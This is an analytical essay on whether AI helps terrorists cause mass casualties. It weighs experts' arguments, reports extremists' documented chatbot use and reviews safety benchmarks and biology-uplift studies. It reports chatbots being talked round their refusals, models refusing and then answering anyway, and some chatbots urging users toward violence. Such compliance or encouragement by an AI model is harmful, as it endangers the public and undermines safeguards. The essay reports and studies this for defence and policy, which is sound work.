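Joy and Rees expected technology to put dangerous abilities within reach of more people. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei added that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to kill strangers. Exceptions such as Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, become famous partly because they are so unusual. An AI model that could guide anyone through the work would give the same ability to people who have much less to lose.

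Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the claim that skilled people are less likely than others to want to kill. Amodei answers that terrorists who succeed at something difficult are bound to be capable, whatever the rest are like. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a complicated attack and only ten have the skill. All the successful attackers will come from those ten, so someone who studied only successful attackers would conclude that terrorists in general are skilled. His answer is sound, but it doesn't establish the original claim.

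Righetti assumes the opposite for this kind of attack. His estimate of willingness is ten times higher for biologists with doctorates than for other science graduates. Biologists are more likely to think of using a virus, and people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. Bruce Ivins, if he was guilty, is an example.

Both could be right, because Amodei means the wish to kill many people, while Righetti means the decision to do it with a virus. An angry 18-year-old may have a much stronger wish to kill than a virologist but never consider using a virus, because the idea seems hopeless. If AI made it seem less hopeless, more such people might try. Righetti allows for this by doubling his estimate of willingness among people without doctorates when AI can help them.

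Age may explain part of the pattern Amodei describes. Many of the offenders PERIL counted were teenagers, too young to have earned a doctorate whatever their personalities.

Amodei's conclusion does not require a negative correlation between skill and willingness to attack. If skilled and unskilled people were equally willing, a tool that gave the skill to ten times as many people would lead to about ten times as many attacks. In Righetti's model, AI raises the number of people able to make and release a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000. With a negative correlation, attacks would increase by a larger factor than the number of able people, because the newcomers would be more willing on average than the experts.

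### Would they have the patience?

Amodei thinks the best objection is that disturbed people may lack the wish or the patience to use a biological weapon. Righetti estimated how quickly would-be attackers give up, using past terrorist plots and a survey of specialists and forecasters. He also looked at how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Of those who put in one month of effort, he thinks about 32 per cent would continue for three months, 16 per cent for six and 8 per cent for a year. The survey's median answers for longer efforts were lower, at about 5 per cent for a year.

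On these figures, the objection reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Most novices would quit within six months, so an AI model would have to help them succeed quickly to make a large difference. A model that shortened a three-year project to two years would help almost nobody, because hardly any novices would last two years.

Amodei replies that motives can change, and points out that methods of murder go in and out of fashion. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, though no new technology explains the change. Biological attacks could catch on in the same way.

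It could also fail to start. Righetti cites research finding that Covid-19 did not seem to make biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of Islamic State or al-Qaeda, even though it showed the world what a new virus can do. Both groups had also steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. A contagious disease would have killed their own supporters. Lone attackers may worry less about that, since they have fewer people to protect.

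Amodei adds that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once", which would be true if everyone who had the wish succeeded. If one in 100 succeeds, about 100 people would need to have it before a successful attack becomes likely. His argument therefore depends on AI becoming good enough to make success common, as well as on there being people who want to kill.

### Is the past a poor guide?

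Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, thinks past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. He concedes that attackers have never killed nearly as many people as the worst accidents and natural disasters. Dam failures after a typhoon in 1975 killed between 25,000 and 250,000 people, and the Black Death killed at least 75 million. But he expects technology to make attacks on that scale possible and to attract a different kind of attacker.

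Kaufman worries about people who want humanity gone and would see no point in a smaller massacre. He thinks such views are unusually common among serious, engineering-minded people who trust moral calculations. Some of them might be able to work in secret for years. His worry is nearly the reverse of Amodei's, because the people he fears are already skilled and disciplined.

One general reason to take him seriously is that people tend to infer future risks only from past experience, a habit Carpenter and colleagues call the "Lucretius problem." They suggest that one team invent detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. This would make people state their assumptions, although the underwriters would still have to guess how many people are willing to carry out such an attack.

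The known cases do not match the patient expert Kaufman describes. Guy Edward Bartkus and James Lee both objected to human births, but each made a small attack instead of waiting for a weapon that could kill everyone. A patient expert would be much harder to notice, which may explain why nobody has found one, but it is not evidence that such people exist.

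## Which technologies could give a small group that reach?

Most weapons kill roughly in proportion to the effort their users put in. Killing a million people with guns would take an army. The argument that a small group could cause a catastrophe therefore applies only to technologies that let a few people do harm far out of proportion to their numbers. The table gives rough answers to four questions about an attack meant to kill many people.

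| Technology | What is scarce? | How much skill? | Does the harm spread by itself? | How good is defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The agent itself, but most equipment is common | High, much of it hands-on | Yes, if the disease is contagious | Slow, because a disease can spread before doctors notice it |
| Chemical weapons | Ingredients in quantity, some under legal controls | Fairly high | No | Evacuation and treatment limit deaths |
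| Radiological weapons | Radioactive material, which hospitals and industry hold under licence | Moderate | No | Evacuation and clean-up |
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Very high | No, though fallout drifts | Almost none after an explosion, so governments guard the material |
| Cyberattacks | Nothing | Low to very high, depending on the target | Yes, some malicious code copies itself | Fairly good if operators act fast |
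| Drones | Nothing | Low for small ones | No | Jamming and interception, with mixed success |
| Advanced AI | Huge data centres to train the best models, far less to run one | Very high to build, low to use | Possibly | Uncertain |

### Nuclear, radiological and chemical weapons

The plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a nuclear bomb comes from large industrial plants that governments run or closely supervise. A small group would have to steal or buy it, even with an AI model that could explain the physics perfectly.

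In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin describes nuclear weapons as a product of "closed" innovation. Governments paid for the work, kept it secret and decided who could take part. In "open" innovation, companies sell a technology to anyone who wants it, and hobbyists find new uses for it.

Kallenborn and Ackerman don't think terrorists could get enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, so a group with that aim would have to provoke nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. That is conceivable but unreliable, since it would probably work only if tensions were high and leaders reacted as the group hoped.

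Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The material is easier to find than plutonium, but an attack would probably cause more fear and expense than deaths. Chemical weapons can kill many people in a confined space, but the chemical does not multiply, so killing many more people takes much more of it.

AI can speed up the design of toxic chemicals, but design is only part of the work. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks* (2022), Cronin describes an experiment by a drug company that normally used its AI model to avoid toxic molecules. Researchers reversed the model's settings, and in less than six hours it listed 40,000 molecules that might work as weapons. Nobody made or tested them. Cronin points out that when drug companies use the same method to look for medicines, very few of the candidates turn out to be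 usable.

### Why biology dominates the debate

Amodei worries about biology far more than any other area because it could cause so much destruction and is so hard to defend against. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons, which can spread by themselves, are the only existing weapons that terrorists could even plausibly make and use to threaten humanity directly.

Biological work is also hard to restrict. Vaccine makers, hospitals and universities buy much of the equipment an attacker would need, so a purchase rarely looks suspicious and a ban would seriously harm medicine. Cronin reported in 2022 that a child could buy a gene-engineering kit online for $169. She thinks this access is mostly good, and says amateurs lack the tacit knowledge to pose a serious threat.

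Cronin wants analysts to stop grouping biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones as "CBRN", because biology has changed so much faster than nuclear and radiological technology. She has a point, since guarding a rare material works well for uranium but can do much less in biology, where the tools are already widespread.

Amodei expects defenders to struggle because they must first detect a disease and then vaccinate and treat enormous numbers of people. Much of the damage would probably come before they were ready. He is more hopeful about computer security, where he thinks defenders could keep up with attackers if they invested enough.

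A biological attack would still be difficult. Cronin thought small groups would struggle to deliver traditional biological weapons in large quantities, and expected such weapons to be used more for assassinations than for mass killings. She worried more about trained insiders, careless experimenters and groups secretly backed by hostile states. Amodei imagines someone different, a loner coached by an AI model, though Cronin was writing before capable chatbots became widely available.

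### Cyberattacks and drones so far

Amodei writes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state-sponsored espionage, but that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people than biological ones. Cyberattacks usually kill only indirectly, by disrupting something that people's lives depend on. In June 2024, criminals used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a test result, caused by the attack, contributed to a patient's death. Such deaths are hard to count because the patients are already ill and a delay is seldom the only cause.

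Armed groups have killed far more directly with drones. Islamic State and the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, were early users of drones to deliver explosives, according to CREST's *Emerging Tech and Terrorism*. The conflict monitor ACLED found in *What's Driving Conflict Today?* (2025) that 469 armed groups outside government had used drones in at least one attack in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Regular use seems to have been much rarer, at least until recently. A researcher whom CREST cites linked only 18 militant groups to more than five drone attacks each between 2013 and 2023.

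More than 90 per cent of these attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). But drone attacks can spread quickly once they reach a new country. Colombia's defence ministry recorded none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025, The Guardian reported. Most targeted police, soldiers or rival armed groups.

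The UN confirmed at least 2,230 civilian deaths in Sudan between January and October 2026, more than 1,630 of them from drone strikes (allAfrica, *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes*, 2026). Non-state groups did not cause all of the drone deaths. The army and its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, have both stepped up their drone strikes (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026), and the published figures do not divide the deaths between them.

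The Rapid Support Forces are also not a small group. They are fighting a civil war, and the deaths came from many strikes over ten months. A handful of people could kill dozens with drones, but to kill thousands they would need a steady supply of drones, explosives and operators. Software that let one person direct hundreds of drones would reduce the need for operators, but the group would still have to buy and arm the drones.

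### What makes violent groups adopt a technology?

*The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, by Broekaert and Clarke, summarises Cronin's "lethal empowerment" theory of which new technologies violent groups adopt. According to the theory, these groups typically choose tools that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and on sale to the public. The tools also tend to belong to a cluster of new technologies that make one another more useful, as smartphones and drones do. They are usually no longer cutting-edge, so other people have already made them reliable.

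Cronin's main historical example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 and which builders used to blast rock. It once sold for 36 cents a pound in Oregon. Anarchists and other revolutionaries took it up, and bombings followed in 52 countries, according to a review of her book in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Her data cover 1,291 bombings, most of them within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, according to War on the Rocks. That suggests availability mattered a great deal, though factories presumably also stood near cities, mines and railways, where bombers would have found more targets anyway.

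Cronin's other main example is the AK-47, a rifle simple enough for soldiers with no previous training. Matthew Ormsbee, who reviewed her book *Power to the People* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, objects that dynamite and rifles were destructive from the start, so we can learn little from them about social media or 3D printers. This is a fair criticism of the broadest version of her argument, but it matters less for drones, which can carry explosives with little modification. According to another review, Cronin does not make a strong case that terrorists can actually carry out the attacks she warns about.

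New tools also take time to master. Broekaert and Clarke describe four phases, in which a group experiments badly, improves its methods, achieves a breakthrough and then faces countermeasures. Islamic State built increasingly lethal vehicle bombs through trial and error. But even a fairly crude weapon can depend on a few experienced people, and the bombs' quality declined towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, largely because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died.

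The theory predicts that most groups won't pursue complex weapons. A biological weapon capable of killing thousands is complex and not for sale, while a gun or a truck is easier to get and more likely to work. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin agrees that most attacks still involve familiar tools. The man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses, but he killed them by driving a truck into a crowd.

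This prediction is only partly reassuring, because it describes what most groups do and a single exception might be enough to cause a catastrophe. CREST notes that a few extremists are pioneers, such as Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan leader who set up a computer network for white supremacists in 1984, when fewer than one in ten Americans owned a computer. Aum Shinrikyo was another exception, because it spent millions on difficult weapons when easier ones were available.

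If AI and better equipment ever made biological weapons cheap and simple, Cronin's theory suggests that more groups would try them, probably after someone else had shown that they worked. Someone who wants to kill everyone might not wait for that proof, because no familiar weapon can kill everyone.

### Three routes to harming all of humanity

Kallenborn and Ackerman examine how terrorists might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, and describe three ways it could happen.

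In an *existential attack*, terrorists try to cause the disaster themselves. They might release an engineered disease or provoke a nuclear war. They might also use technologies that don't yet exist, such as self-replicating nanorobots or an artificial superintelligence (an AI that outperforms people at every mental task). Any such attack would require extraordinary ability, but Kallenborn and Ackerman believe biotechnology may eventually put a microbe dangerous enough for one within terrorists' reach.

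An *existential spoiler* is an attack on the measures that protect people from some other disaster. For example, if a large asteroid were heading for Earth, a saboteur inside a space agency could kill everyone by delaying the mission to deflect it for long enough. Such an attack might take little skill, but its success depends on timing. If terrorists disrupted a climate summit, governments could hold another a few weeks later. Few terrorists would have any reason to sabotage an asteroid mission, and astronomers know of no asteroid that large due to hit Earth for centuries.

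*Systemic harm* is a side effect of an attack that the terrorists may not have intended. A biological attack that killed thousands might lead governments to restrict research so tightly that scientists were unprepared for a later natural pandemic. A major attack could also distract governments from other dangers or provoke a reckless response. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a state removing a superintelligence's safeguards to hunt down a terrorist group. Even an unskilled attacker could set off such a chain of events, though most of the damage would come from how other people responded.

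Among these routes, attacks that would cause a global disaster more directly require more ability, while easier attacks depend on an unlikely series of other events. For this reason, Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the likelihood of harm on this scale to be "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". They did not calculate this likelihood, and they describe their comparison of the routes as preliminary.

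### What has changed since 2023?

Kallenborn and Ackerman expected "deskilling", a decline in the education and experience that biological work requires, to bring dangerous techniques within reach of more people. Specialists had been arguing about this for years. Tucker (2011), in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, described one camp that stressed the importance of tacit knowledge and another that expected it to matter less over time. Kallenborn and Ackerman cited Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) among those who considered the threat overblown.

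Evidence since then suggests that deskilling is uneven. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that AI has helped much more with computer work than with laboratory work. This unevenness matters because a project can fail at its hardest step even if every other step has become easy.

Kallenborn and Ackerman's discussion of AI is more dated. They treated AI mainly as a future superintelligence that terrorists might build or control, and mentioned only briefly that AI could make other weapons easier to obtain. That second possibility now looks more urgent, because millions of people already have access to AI models that give detailed technical advice. Kallenborn and Ackerman thought an existential attack would need expertise far beyond that of a typical terrorist group, but a group no longer has to find all of its expertise among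 its own members. It still needs someone who can do the physical work.

They also expected safety standards to be of little use, since terrorists would ignore them. That holds for open-weight models, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts whether or not the user cares about safety.

The phrase "near to medium term" needs rechecking too. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields could be one or two years away, though it might take much longer. If it arrives that soon, a forecast that depends on terrorists lacking expertise could quickly go out of date.

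Even so, the conclusion about extinction probably still holds for now, because better advice does not remove the natural barriers to a disease that kills everyone or put an asteroid on course for Earth. But Kallenborn and Ackerman had "little doubt" that terrorists with biological weapons could cause mass casualties.

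## How have violent extremists used AI so far?

Violent extremists have mostly used AI to make propaganda, but since 2025 more of them have also used chatbots to prepare attacks. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in October 2026, examines twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which the plotters had help from a chatbot. It focuses on planning rather than propaganda. The centre has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in those regions since the start of 2025.

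Twelve plots are too few to show what is typical, and researchers only learn of cases that police or prosecutors choose to disclose. ICCT's first example is a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack for ideological reasons. They alleged the teenager had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", which could mean anything from looking up opening hours to working out every step.

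Better-documented cases from the same period involve very different people. Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ASIS cites the explosion as an example of a mass-casualty event, but Livelsberger was the only person who died. He also had years of military training, so he was not a novice.

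In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland, after spending months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot. That took about as much patience as Amodei's imagined loner would need, but the boy was planning a knife attack. Analysts at ISD called the attack nihilistic, while other specialists saw the hallmarks of violent misogyny.

McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that, outside the regions ICCT studied, a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Macdonald and Czerwinsky, 2026) reports that the perpetrators of the Palm Springs bombing and of the shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, also used AI.

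It is hard to say whether the chatbots changed what happened, because nobody knows what these people would have done without them. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, thinks AI is unlikely to make attacks more successful, because success depends on many other things. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), he compares chatbots to the "virtual planners" who used to contact people over social media from conflict zones and urge them to attack. Some lone attackers now turn to a chatbot for that support. By his account, more attacks will involve AI even if the total number of attacks does not rise.

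### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist movement Boko Haram. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, according to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), and she published her study in July 2026. The interviewees came from both of Boko Haram's rival factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State.

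Former members told her that foreign jihadists had visited their camps to teach selected commanders how to use AI. The visits to the faction aligned with Islamic State took place between 2023 and 2025, and about 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops and helped set up accounts. Both factions then created specialist units to query AI models, manage paid subscriptions and pass advice to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and had to send their questions up the chain of command, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The models sometimes refused to help, but former members said trained users could often get round these refusals.

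The factions used AI for conventional warfare. They asked it to identify captured equipment, to help repair weapons and improve explosives, and to explain what had gone wrong after an attack. One former fighter said the group had sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60, and that AI later helped them learn that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

Some of the results were less useful. One faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film, hoping its fighters could jump over trenches. Eight riders made the jump and 18 died in training, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

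Some interviewees also said that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and some expressed openness to them. Juelich treats this as a warning, although considering such weapons is far from trying to make them, and she found no sign that the group had used AI to pursue them.

### Can former members be believed?

Former members of an armed group may play down their own part in the violence or exaggerate what they know to seem important. Those who agree to talk may also differ from members who stayed.

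But there are reasons to take the basic story seriously. According to *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and spoke to each person about twice on average, so she had a chance to notice if an account changed. Members of rival factions described similar training from different contacts, and they are unlikely to have agreed on a story beforehand. The accounts also include the deaths of 18 men practising a motorcycle stunt, which someone trying to impress a researcher would probably have left out.

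The interviews are much weaker evidence of what the group gained from AI. One man said that the group's bombs became more powerful after it consulted AI, and he may be right. But bomb-makers also improve with practice, and Boko Haram had been making bombs for about a decade before ChatGPT existed. Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks the group couldn't have carried out otherwise. The study also doesn't assess whether the group's methods would work against the latest safeguards. The companies whose chatbots the group used could check parts of the story against their records, if they can identify the accounts.

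### How often will a chatbot help?

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, sent nearly 2,500 requests drawn from real terrorist activity to 27 AI models and graded the answers. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026) reports that about a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the requests. In another 15 per cent of cases, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway.

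Two of the 27 models were open-weight models whose safety controls had been removed by third parties. They complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests, which raised the average. If every model received the same number of requests, these two could account for up to 7 of the 32 percentage points of usable answers. Even then, the other 25 models would still have given usable answers to about 27 per cent of requests.

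How alarming this is depends on what "usable" means. An answer can be accurate and detailed and still be no better than the first page of a web search. In *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, says his team accounted for this by using software to run equivalent web searches, gathering what a competent person could find in a similar time, and grading the difference. By this measure, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available.

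One such answer in about 90 requests is a low bar, and the category combines explosives with weapons that are far harder to make. The comparison also depends on the quality of the searches, because a poor search makes the AI model look more helpful than it is. Hadley's team graded text, and nobody tried to carry out the instructions, so the benchmark does not measure uplift in practice.

Hadley concedes that a determined person can eventually find most information elsewhere. He worries more about conversation, and says that having a "bomb-making coach" is quite different from finding a manual. Amodei makes the same point about technical support, and it is probably the best reason to think chatbots matter. But the benchmark did not test coaching, because each request was a single question in English with no follow-up. The requests also covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse the organisation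 had listed. Hadley therefore regards the figures as a minimum. That is probably true of what the models would say to a persistent user, but not of what such a user could then do.

Later tests produced more dramatic headlines. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism reported that three in five of more than 130 models had failed a new version of its test. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave a single complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model could therefore refuse hundreds of requests and still fail because of one answer. The result doesn't mean that three in five models usually help terrorists, though the standard may be sensible for a product with millions of users. In November the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress,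 reported that four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them, according to Juelich. The person who asked for such a plan might still be unable to carry it out, even if it looked viable to an investigator.

### Can chatbots make people more violent?

A chatbot might also affect whether someone wants to attack. Designers train chatbots to be agreeable, and many chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. This is mostly harmless in tasks like planning a holiday, but it could be dangerous when the user has a grievance.

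The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand, has built a benchmark called Elevate to test how safely chatbots handle conversations involving radicalization to violence. It released the benchmark in November 2026 after testing 11 chatbots. Two of the designers describe their method in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* (Windeler and Rice). They simulate long conversations between a chatbot and a vulnerable user, whose messages come from research into real extremist activity. A panel that includes people who help others leave extremist movements checks whether the messages are realistic.

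Some simulated users want information about extremist ideas, and the chatbot should recognise the danger and withhold some or all of an answer. Others express a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making their views more extreme. Judges then score each conversation, and the chatbot fails if most of them give it a failing score.

In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), Mackenzie Rice of the foundation acknowledges that the judges disagreed about where harm begins. Such disagreement is hard to avoid because most people who complain angrily to a chatbot will never hurt anyone. Majority voting gives a clear result, but it treats a conversation that alarmed every judge the same as one that alarmed a bare majority. Because simulated users cannot become more violent, Elevate can show that a chatbot encourages a grievance, but other research would be needed to show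 how that encouragement affects a person.

Some chatbots have responded badly in other tests. In conversations that ISD held for *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (ISD, 2026), a user expressed fears about crime by migrants to Arya, the chatbot of the social network Gab. Arya replied, "Arm your household now," and suggested forming a patrol of "trusted White men". Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that Nomi, a companion chatbot, defended feminism at first but stopped after ten exchanges. Gab is popular with the far right, so Arya's replies are weak evidence of how mainstream chatbots behave. The same research suggests that chatbots could also help to weaken extremist beliefs.

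In March 2026 the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published a test in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds. Eight of ten popular chatbots helped them plan violence, and one, Character.AI, encouraged it in seven cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The test produced more than 700 responses, so if each chatbot gave about 70, Character.AI encouraged violence in roughly one in ten of its responses.

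None of this shows that chatbots have created attackers. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is turning more people into terrorists. She thinks it may confirm what someone is inclined to believe, and so speed up a process that has already begun. The Finnish boy's case fits this view, since it is unclear whether he would have given up without a chatbot.

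### Teenagers and organised groups

Macdonald and Czerwinsky compared how AI is useful to four kinds of extremist: Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, incels (men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, some of whom blame women for it) and other violent misogynists, and nihilistic networks. All four make images and videos with AI, but for different purposes. Jihadists tend to avoid gore and human faces and prefer lions, horses and masked fighters. The extreme right turns mass murderers into jokes, for example by showing the Christchurch attacker on a child's pink bicycle, often alongside the number of people he killed. Crude AI memes are also common in violent nihilistic communities.

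Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue that safety tests designed around explicit instructions or obvious slogans miss much of this material. For example, a filter designed to detect weapons would not flag a depiction of a killer on a pink bicycle. According to VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026), their full report calls for separate tests for different kinds of extremist, designed with help from specialists. This is good advice for moderating propaganda, but differences in taste between these groups do not show which of them could use AI to kill more people.

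Money and organisation probably matter more for that than ideology does. Boko Haram has trainers, paid accounts and people whose job is to use AI, and its units can keep working when a member dies or leaves. It can also test AI's advice if its commanders are willing to lose fighters. A teenager plotting alone has none of this and risks attracting attention with every experiment. Other armed groups may be going further. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had found a weapons-development cell, and an article listed in GNET's *Posts tagged with ‘Artificial Intelligence’* links the case to the Houthis and missile technology.

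Nihilistic offenders could learn from more capable people. In *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, Neves (2026) includes them among the extremists taking up AI, but finds that cybercriminals cause the most sophisticated harm. The boundary between criminals and extremists is also eroding. Networks such as 764 already share online spaces with hackers, so new techniques could easily spread to them, although hackers can mostly teach them about computers.

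### What about much larger attacks?

By July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack. It linked these cases to more than 70 deaths, though AI did not necessarily cause them. The average is a little over two deaths per case, about the same as in the attacks by nihilistic offenders that PERIL counted. The two collections can't be properly compared, because Tech Against Terrorism's includes foiled plots and PERIL's covers only completed attacks, but there is no sign yet that attackers who use AI kill on a different scale.

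The cases show that some people who want to kill will ask a chatbot for help, and at least one kept using it for months. But they used it to prepare attacks with familiar weapons, and most could have carried out something similar without it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack involving AI as still to come. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen.

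Public cases also lag behind the technology. Hadley points out that prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier, when models were less capable. Someone working patiently on a more difficult weapon would not appear in the record until police found them or they attacked. Someone who ran an open-weight model on their own computer would leave no chat logs with a company. But so many people now use chatbots that a growing number of attackers will have used one, even if it made no difference to the attack.

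Hadley summarises the argument of some sceptics who share Cronin's view that terrorists prefer cheap, simple tools, and who think AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. He largely accepts this description of terrorists but draws the opposite conclusion. An open-weight model without safety controls is cheap, simple and hard to detect, so terrorists with these preferences should want one. He is probably right that they will, but the theory only predicts which tools people will adopt, and a popular tool may still not help with the hardest tasks. Removing the controls can also make a model perform worse.

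Boko Haram had shown some interest in mass-casualty weapons and had organised access to AI, but it used AI for guns, bombs and tactics. These may have been enough for its purposes, it may have lacked the skill and materials for anything else, or the models may have been no help with mass-casualty weapons. Juelich's interviews do not show which explanation is right. Each has different implications for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and has no territory or supporters to protect.

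## Does AI help people acquire the skills for biological weapons?

Juelich's interviews don't establish why Boko Haram kept to guns and bombs. One possible explanation is that AI models are little help with weapons that are harder to make. Researchers can test this by giving novices harmless work that calls for similar skills, then comparing those who have an AI model with those who have only the internet. So far, AI has helped novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but modestly or not at all in the laboratory. The laboratory results all come from models released by August 2025, which are now well out of date.

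### Four kinds of test

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A model answers hard questions about laboratory work | Whether the model knows what experts know | Whether a novice would ask the right question or could act on the answer |
| Planning exercise | People write a plan and specialists grade it | Whether AI makes plans more accurate or complete | Whether anyone could carry the plan out |
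| Computer task | Novices solve biology problems on a screen, with or without AI | Whether novices can get good answers out of a model | All physical work |
| Laboratory trial | Novices carry out harmless procedures, with or without AI | Whether AI changes what people can do at the bench | Obtaining materials, working in secret, and everything after the laboratory |

Laboratory trials provide the most relevant evidence, and they do not always cost more than benchmarks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that the largest trial cost $1.9 million, while one leading biology benchmark cost $0.4 million and another cost $2.9 million. Time is a bigger problem than cost, because four people worked on that trial for more than a year and testing a new model requires a new group of novices. Researchers can rerun a benchmark much faster, so there are far more benchmark scores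 than trials.

### Knowledge tests and written plans

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot specialised laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. Chan and colleagues report scores of 43.8 per cent for the model and 22.1 per cent for the virologists.

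The virologists did better than their score suggests. Test-takers had to pick out every true statement in a list, and someone guessing at random on a list of five would succeed about once in 32 tries. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask a colleague, as most would in real life. Still, the model's answers showed much of the knowledge expected of specialists, and this result was a major reason people came to believe that AI could replace a missing expert.

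The test is less informative about novices, because experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the details that mattered. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter or recognise a bad answer.

Planning exercises test people who are using AI, but the best-known ones are old. In an early classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots took less than an hour to suggest candidate agents and ways to obtain them. Controlled studies were less alarming. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 made their answers at most slightly more accurate than the internet alone did, a difference that could be due to chance. RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans people wrote with AI and those they wrote without it. Chan and colleagues summarise all three and treat them as the starting point of the debate. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the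 two negative results are weak evidence about current models.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer tasks. They used eight sets of biology problems and allowed participants up to 13 hours for some of them. Ten people without a scientific background worked through the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing problems either with AI or without it. The AI users could use several leading models from the first half of 2025.

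Novices with AI got a little over 17 per cent of the problems right, compared with about 5 per cent for novices without it, so they were roughly three and a half times as accurate. The headline result puts this at 4.16 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for a ratio of odds (right answers per wrong answer), and the 4.16 seems to be one too. The effect is still large, although novices with AI got more than four-fifths of the problems wrong.

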